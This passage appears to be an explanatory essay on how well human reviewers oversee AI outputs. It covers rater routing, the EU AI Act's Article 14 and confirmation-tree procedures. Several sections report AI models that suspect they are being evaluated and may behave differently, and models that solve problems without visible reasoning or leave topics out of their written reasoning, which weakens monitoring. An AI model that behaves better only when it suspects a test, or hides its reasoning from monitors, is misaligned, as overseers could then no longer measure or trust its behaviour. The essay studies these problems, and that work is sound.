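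Shi and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores to match the models' real accuracy more closely across all tasks together, but within a single task the average gap was still 14 to 18 points. A stated 80% might mean 95% accuracy on one task and 65% on another. Rescaling also does little to improve discrimination. The theorem on combining calibrated judges showed that following the surer judge can fail even when both are perfectly calibrated, and in these tests neither was close to perfect calibration.

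Other signals did little better. One router used a language model to predict whether people were likely to have an advantage on each question. It found more of the cases that people could correct, but also replaced more of the AI's right answers. The researchers also examined the internal activity of Qwen, a smaller model whose workings are open to inspection, for signs that an answer was wrong. This improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others. Access to the internals did not give a reliable signal either, so companies keeping their models closed is only part of the difficulty.

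### Different mistakes, and lucky guesses

A second model could be used instead of human raters. In the test of Kickstarter forecasts, combining two strong models worked better than adding a human investor. Shi and colleagues found more potential in adding people than in adding a second model. The errors of people and a model correlated at 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60. Choosing the correct answer whenever either people or one of the models gave it would have produced 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 74.9% for the same selection between the two models.

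These figures probably overstate how much knowledge people add to the models' answers, because perfect selection also counts lucky guesses. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether a plan is safe, someone who tosses a coin will be right in half of the cases that the model gets wrong, and their errors will not correlate with the model's. The coin tosses would score very well on these measures, but no routing rule could predict when to follow them. A majority vote of three people removes only some of this luck.

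The real opportunity is therefore smaller than 12.7%, and nobody knows by how much. One way to find out would be to collect many more ratings for each item. These would separate the items that people consistently get right and the model gets wrong, where people must have a real advantage, from the items on which people split almost evenly, where a majority of three is not much better than a guess.

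### Help that reduced the number of corrections

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of the two kinds of help from the earlier study. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. These appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so that raters would not simply pick the answer with the highest score. In the other, Gemini divided the item into smaller questions and answered those on which its confidence was high.

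| Help | Accuracy on all items | On items the model got wrong | On items the model got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help were right far less often on the items the model got wrong. With the candidate answers, the share of items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the best result any routing rule could reach fell from 78% to about 72%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might adopt Gemini's smaller questions for the two-point gain and lose many of the corrections it employs raters to make.

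The loss is most worrying on safety questions. In one set of tasks, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. With help, they became better at recognising safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

Hiding the model's ranking did not protect raters from its mistakes. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one on a test of spotting lies, and 16% did on a test of judging which reply a user preferred. They could not see which answer the model ranked first, so the reasons it gave for that answer may have been more convincing.

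The smaller questions often left raters with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The method was supposed to divide the work between person and AI, but here it mostly gave raters another set of finished answers to review.

Routing did not undo this harm. Raters who had worked through the smaller questions were more confident, so the routing rule used their answers more often. The final result was 0.5 points worse than with unaided raters, although the difference could be due to chance.

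### How far these results apply

The raters in all three studies were paid members of the public, who earned $15 for about an hour's work in the largest study. A security engineer reviewing an agent's code, or a native speaker judging a question about their own culture, might correct many more errors and be harder to mislead. But the radiologists who saw an AI's chest X-ray estimates also didn't improve on average, so expertise alone may not be enough.

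Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for models, accepting only those on which their screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model already scored 95.8%. Choosing hard tasks makes sense for studying how people can help, but it partly explains the near tie between people and AI. People may add much less to everyday oversight work. Newer models than those in the studies would probably also leave fewer errors to correct.

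The largest study's evidence on AI help is weaker than its numbers of items and raters suggest. The researchers tested each kind of help in a separate study and kept no records showing that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The models that provided the help also could not search the web, while the models in the comparison could do so on two of the data sets. This may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. It is much less likely to explain the fall in accuracy on items that the model got wrong, which occurred with both kinds of help and matches the result of the mammography experiment.

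Comparisons of people's ratings with and without AI help can easily go wrong. Shi and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in their own data. On one data set, they had counted about seven unaided ratings per question but only about three aided ones. This made the help look harmful, because a majority of seven is more accurate than a majority of three. On another, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, which made the help look useful. An institution that compares its reviewers with and without AI should check for both problems before it believes the result.

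### When there is no answer key

All of these tests used questions with known answers, but the most important judgments about AI systems, such as whether a model might cause a catastrophe, have none. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long assessment of this question, the *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues, in a chain of claims, that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment the company knows of should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

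METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence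 suggested.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while doubting the method behind it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that the risk is low. A method reports low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 80% of cases where it is high. After a report of low risk, the reviewer should be 91% sure. The report is probably correct, but the reviewer has learned almost nothing from it. If the method reported low risk in only 10% of high-risk cases, the reviewer could be almost 99% sure.

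The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will also become weaker as models improve. A company that took their verdict as approval of its methods, and used those methods on a much stronger model, would be doing something the reviewers did not endorse.

No one can score this kind of review soon afterwards, either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50. A year without a catastrophe would hardly favour either estimate, because the first expert gave it a probability of 99.9% and the second 98%. Researchers studying bail decisions could at least compare judges who released different numbers of people, but there is no such comparison here.

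Access to more evidence helps, but does not settle every disagreement. METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

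The AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying such reports, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught a model to do well on them. A reviewer of these scores is in much the same position as the analyst using an opaque model with no track record.

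### Models that suspect a test

Anyone reviewing test results also has to assume the model behaves the same way outside the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

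This does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Anthropic has its own measure, based on the model's internal activity during automated tests. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that a judge model linked awareness of the test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test records. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better or worse.

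If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it suspects are tests, and it suspects 96% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in about 1.2% of cases. Running more tests will only make the 1.2% estimate more precise, because the error is bias, not noise. The testers could look separately at the tests the model did not suspect, but 1,000 tests would include only 40 of these, with about two instances of misbehaviour. Those 40 might also be unusual in other ways.

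Reviewers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less complete. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models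 do this in ordinary use.

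## Rules that require human review, and procedures that use it better

Lawmakers increasingly rely on human reviewers, although reviewers miss many of a model's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, lending, education, medicine and public services. Institutions that use these systems will need overseers whether or not review makes decisions more accurate, so how they organise the review matters.

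### What Article 14 requires

The requirement comes from Article 14 of the Act. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

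- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

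As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

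The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that this rule depends only on whether a person took part, while Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective. A clerk who approves every output unread may therefore satisfy the GDPR rule but not Article 14. An overseer under Article 14 need not take part in every decision, as long as they can step in. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

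Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers must catch. European standards bodies are working on the details, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight, was open for public comment until October 7. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias and trained, and that there is a stop button. A company could pass this check even if its overseers never caught an error. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors they catch. This is much more informative, but it requires research expertise, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat the test whenever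 the system or staff change.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists more questions for companies that screen job applicants with language models. They include when staff should override the system, how the system alerts staff to those situations, and how it logs their overrides. A company that answered these questions well would at least have the records it needs to test properly whether its staff improve on the system's outputs.

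### What overseers can deliver

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight can catch errors only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions work. Weaknesses at these stages multiply. If the information on screen reveals 60% of errors, and the overseer notices half of those and corrects 80% of the ones they notice, oversight removes only 24% of errors, before counting any correct answers the overseer makes wrong.

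The table sets the five abilities in Article 14 beside the evidence on each.

| Ability | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Notice malfunctions | Child-abuse call screeners caught many scores that were too low but fewer that were too high |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training reduces the bias but does not remove it |
| Interpret the output | Radiologists tended to raise their estimates after middling AI probabilities that should have lowered them |
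| Decide when to override | About 90% of bail judges in one city did worse than the model |
| Stop the system | The experiments on reviewers did not test this |

Being aware of a bias does not prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. (This is a share of the remaining errors, so it does not show whether the help raised or lowered the total.)

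The European Commission's own research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the main risks that Article 14 is meant to reduce. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one person from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more if that person did well at solving sums or paid back more money. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

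The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic. Participants were still as likely to follow its advice as the fair AI's. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

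Participants also often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Some of these departures matched their own preferences, including one for compatriots. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The choices were artificial, and a real recruiter would know more about each applicant, but the experiment shows that a warning and an explanation may not be enough.

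The two-person rule for biometric matches should work better than a single check, provided the checkers make different mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false match 9% of the time. But both compare the same two faces, so a close lookalike that fools one will often fool the other.

### Green's case against oversight policies

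Ben Green, a legal scholar and computer scientist, thinks rules requiring human review can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' freedom to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them, so the policies make bad algorithms look safe.

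One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a secret formula that predicts reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He argues that if the court did not trust the formula, it should have kept it from judges until someone improved it.

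Oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but they had no say in the department leaders' decision to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Some guidelines treat a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which pushes institutions to produce overrides. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a manager expects reviewers to override ten. Even a reviewer who finds all five errors must then change five correct answers to wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 95%. Green advises fixing or abandoning any model that needs frequent overrides.

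*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to companies that use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure customers without evidence. They add that the law can reward this. The GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply only where no person is involved, and a proposed EU AI liability law, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role.

Green wants "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm has proved and how much the decision depends on individual judgment. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly alone. People would make decisions that need a lot of judgment, with an algorithm's help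 only if rigorous research showed a benefit. The agency would test its oversight plan in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and monitor overrides of the algorithm afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance technology.

The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this proposal. Later studies have mostly supported Green's doubts about reviewers, but child-protection staff did much better than bail judges, so an agency can learn from testing its own staff. The tests would also have to measure how well the model performs alone, because Green asks mainly whether the algorithm improves human decisions. The burden of proof is also uneven, because an agency would need evidence to add an algorithm but none to keep relying on unaided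 officials, who may be biased or inconsistent themselves.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Even if review doesn't make decisions more accurate, an institution may want a person who can answer for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test for this called tracing, which requires someone who understood the system and could influence what it did. A manager who is formally responsible but can neither understand nor change the system fails the test, as does a reviewer who must clear 200 cases a day from an opaque model. An executive who chose the model, knows its error rate and can withdraw it comes much closer to passing, which supports Green's view of where responsibility belongs.

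People also want to be able to appeal to a person. An appeal can improve accuracy because the applicant may supply a fact that the model lacked, such as proof that they have repaid a debt. Green objects that applicants have to ask for a review after the harm has happened, and that many don't know how. Appeals also reveal only wrongful rejections, since people don't appeal when they receive a loan they should have been denied.

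A reviewer can consider values that the model does not score, such as the welfare of a defendant's children. But the hiring experiment shows that reviewers' values can include a preference for their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An institution should therefore decide in advance which values may justify an override, and record overrides based on values separately from those that correct a prediction.

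The power to stop a system is the easiest of these reasons to defend, because the person who uses it has to notice that something has gone wrong overall, such as the share of high-risk scores halving overnight, rather than predict individual cases better than the model. A reviewer who sees one case at a time might never notice such a change. The person with this power also needs to be able to use it without fear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they process.

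These are good reasons to have accountable executives, an appeals office and someone who monitors the system, but they don't require a person to recheck every output. Where the law or the institution calls for case-by-case review, the way the review is done can make a large difference.

### Two independent answers and a tiebreaker

In the usual procedure, a reviewer sees the model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

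The final answer therefore differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. In 1,000 cases:

- The AI is wrong in 200, and both people are right in 49% of those, so the tree corrects 98 answers.
- The AI is right in 800, and both people are wrong in 9% of those, so the tree spoils 72.

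The result is 826 right answers, or 82.6%. If one person's answer had always replaced the AI's, it would have corrected 140 wrong answers and made 240 right answers wrong. Requiring a second person to agree raises the share of overrides that are right from 37% to 58%.

If people are right only 60% of the time, the tree corrects 72 wrong answers but spoils 128 right ones, so accuracy falls to 74.4%. With an 80% accurate AI, people must be right two thirds of the time for the tree to break even. That threshold rises as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

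| AI accuracy | Accuracy people need for the tree to match the AI |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 91% |

The gain can disappear if people tend to make the same errors as the AI. Suppose people are still right 70% of the time overall, but get only half of the AI's 200 errors right and three quarters of the other 800 cases. The tree then corrects 50 of the AI's answers and changes 50 right answers to wrong ones. Errors that the two people share also reduce the gain. If the second person repeats the first one's answer in more than about one case in five, and otherwise errs independently, the tree does worse than the AI alone.

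Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. To simulate the procedure, they combined recorded human and AI answers in every possible way or in a large sample of ways. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. The AI was more accurate than the average person in each case, and the errors overlapped too much for the people to make up the difference.

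So the tree is a good replacement for a panel of people, such as the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many European screening programmes. It can also suit an institution that must involve people and wants to lose as little accuracy as possible. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual procedure on ten datasets, with about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points on the pooled data.

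The difference came from the one-third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows the published averages per 1,000 cases.

| Cases of disagreement | Number | Right when people see the AI's advice | Right with a tiebreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own answer, which was a mistake more often than not. The tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI more often, but they also missed more of its errors. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have got 210 right, so on these rough averages the tree only matched the AI.

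The tree also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, but it was compared with a single person who saw the AI's advice. Two people with that advice might have done better than one. The people in these data also didn't know that the case was in dispute. A real tiebreaker would know, and might answer differently.

The tree performs badly when people have little skill at the task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the tree would be right about 69% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation sometimes did better. The tree also would not meet all of Article 14, because it assigns nobody to watch for malfunctions or stop the system.

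### Averaging and correcting reviewers' numbers

For probabilities and other numbers, the simplest procedure is to collect the reviewer's estimate before they see the model's, then average the two with a fixed weight, which software can do easily. The fixed weight keeps the reviewer from giving the model too little weight in one case and too much in the next. In the chest X-ray experiment, a formula that combined the two estimates beat the AI alone, while radiologists who combined them in their heads gained nothing on average.

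Averaging fails when the reviewer is much weaker than the model or mostly repeats its errors. The investor's ranking, for example, made the best language model's ranking worse when the two were averaged. Averaging also fails when an analyst knows a fact that settles the question. If the analyst knows that a ceasefire has already collapsed and says 0%, giving that estimate a weight of one quarter only lowers the model's 70% to 52.5%. A fixed weight therefore needs an exception for such facts.

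When reviewers adjust a model's forecasts, a formula can use their past adjustments to correct new ones. Suppose planners have raised sales forecasts by 100 units on average, and sales then exceeded the software's forecasts by an average of 40. The company could apply only 40% of each future increase, and use a different percentage for reductions, which tend to be more reliable. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) tested a more flexible version, in which an algorithm learns how to weight human judgment against the model's predictions. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than leaving planners' adjustments unchanged, correcting them with a simpler formula, or combining the planners' forecasts with the model's.

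The main drawback is that the formula needs a record of past forecasts, adjustments and outcomes. The formula can also shrink the best adjustments along with the worst. If the company had passed on only 40% of the increase made by the planner who knew about a supermarket promotion, the forecast would have been 680 instead of 800, and the error would have more than tripled. Once planners notice that the company cuts their increases, they may ask for 500 units to get 200, which makes the old record misleading.

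### Limiting overrides to new information

An institution could instead ask reviewers to change an output only when they can name something relevant that the model did not use. This targets the most common fault in the records of demand planners and bail judges, which was changing outputs without useful information. The best direct evidence is the online experiment on product sales, in which encouraging people to make changes only on this basis reduced errors by about a third.

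The reviewer needs a list of the model's inputs from the vendor to tell which facts are new to the model. The reviewer can then record on the form what the new fact is, when they learned it and how far it should move the estimate. An analyst might write "commander replaced this morning, lowers the chance from 80% to 57%", but "situation feels unstable" would not qualify because it doesn't identify a new fact.

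The rule works less well when nobody can tell what information the model already uses, as with a language model trained on much of the internet. Reviewers may also learn to write acceptable reasons for changes they wanted to make anyway. If only overrides require written reasons, busy staff will accept more outputs, including wrong ones. The institution could reduce this effect by also requesting reasons for a random sample of accepted outputs.

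A complete ban on other overrides would conflict with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override an output "in any particular situation". It would also rule out legitimate exceptions based on values. Requiring a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County did for its riskiest calls, is easier to defend. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

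### Choosing reviewers by their overrides

Some reviewers improve on a model, so an institution could let them make the overrides and give the others a different job. Bail judges who did well tended to keep doing well, which suggests that an institution can identify good reviewers from their past overrides.

*Beyond AI advice* examines how the choice of tiebreaker affects the confirmation tree. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When someone from the weakest third answered first and someone from the strongest third broke ties, the tree was 17 points more accurate than the first person with AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the weakest third, it was about one point less accurate. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors answer first and save its best diagnosticians for disagreements.

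These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The researchers ranked people on the same answers they then fed into the tree, so some of the top third were just lucky, especially in the data sets where each person judged about two dozen cases or fewer. They also ranked people by general accuracy rather than by their overrides.

An institution needs about 100 overrides to tell a reviewer whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. A reviewer who overrides 5% of cases would have to review 2,000 cases to reach that number. Among 20 reviewers who all guess, the luckiest will typically get about 59 of 100 right, so a manager should confirm a good record on later cases before relying on it. Even a long record may be misleading in lending or bail, where some outcomes are never observed.

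### A routine for measuring review

All of these procedures depend on facts about a particular model and its reviewers. An organisation can collect them as part of its ordinary work:

1. Save the model's output and version number before anyone sees the case.
2. In a random sample of cases, have the reviewer record their own answer or probability before they see the output.
3. Show the output, then save the final decision, the reason for any change and the time the reviewer spent.
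4. When the outcome is known, score the model alone, the reviewer alone and the final decision on the same cases.
5. Mix in some closed cases with known answers and deliberately wrong outputs, along with closed cases whose outputs are right.

Suppose an organisation does this for 2,000 yes-or-no cases, and reviewers override 100 outputs. If 60 of the overrides are right and 40 wrong, review has added a net 20 right answers, which raises accuracy by one percentage point. The margin of error is also about 20 answers, so the organisation should continue before drawing a conclusion. It should also check the overrides separately for groups such as men and women or different nationalities, because an average gain can hide discrimination.

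Reviewers' independent answers show why review succeeds or fails. Suppose the model is wrong in 200 of the sampled cases, and the final decisions are right in only 20 of those. If reviewers were right in 80 of the 200 before seeing the output, they gave up at least 60 correct answers, and a procedure that keeps their judgment separate might help. If they were right in only 25, they mostly didn't know enough to correct the model, and the organisation needs better-informed reviewers or a better model.

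Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the model's output may change how they review. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of an algorithm's advice, but it can also make them defend a bad first guess. This is another reason to do it in a random sample of cases, which the organisation can compare with cases in which reviewers saw the output immediately.

An organisation can plant errors among the model's outputs to measure reviewers' vigilance without waiting long for outcomes. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The errors should resemble real faults, such as a missing record or figures from the wrong patient, and should be rare enough that staff do not start looking for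 them. Staff should know that the organisation runs such tests, and the software must keep test cases from affecting real decisions. The catch rate cannot replace the scores on real cases, because a model's own mistakes may be much harder to spot than planted ones.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. A lender that can afford the losses could approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have rejected and see who repays. A child-protection agency cannot leave children at risk for an experiment, but it could ask experienced staff from elsewhere to judge a sample of closed cases without seeing the score or the original decision. Their judgments would be opinions, however, rather than outcomes.

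The routine takes time, mostly for the independent answers. At ten minutes each, 1,000 of them take about 170 hours. A small company may struggle to afford this. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with checklists and adding tests where the checklist answers are unclear, which may be enough for a simple system with a stable record. A hospital or court that already pays for thousands of reviews a year could run the routine for a small fraction of what those reviews cost, and should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model.
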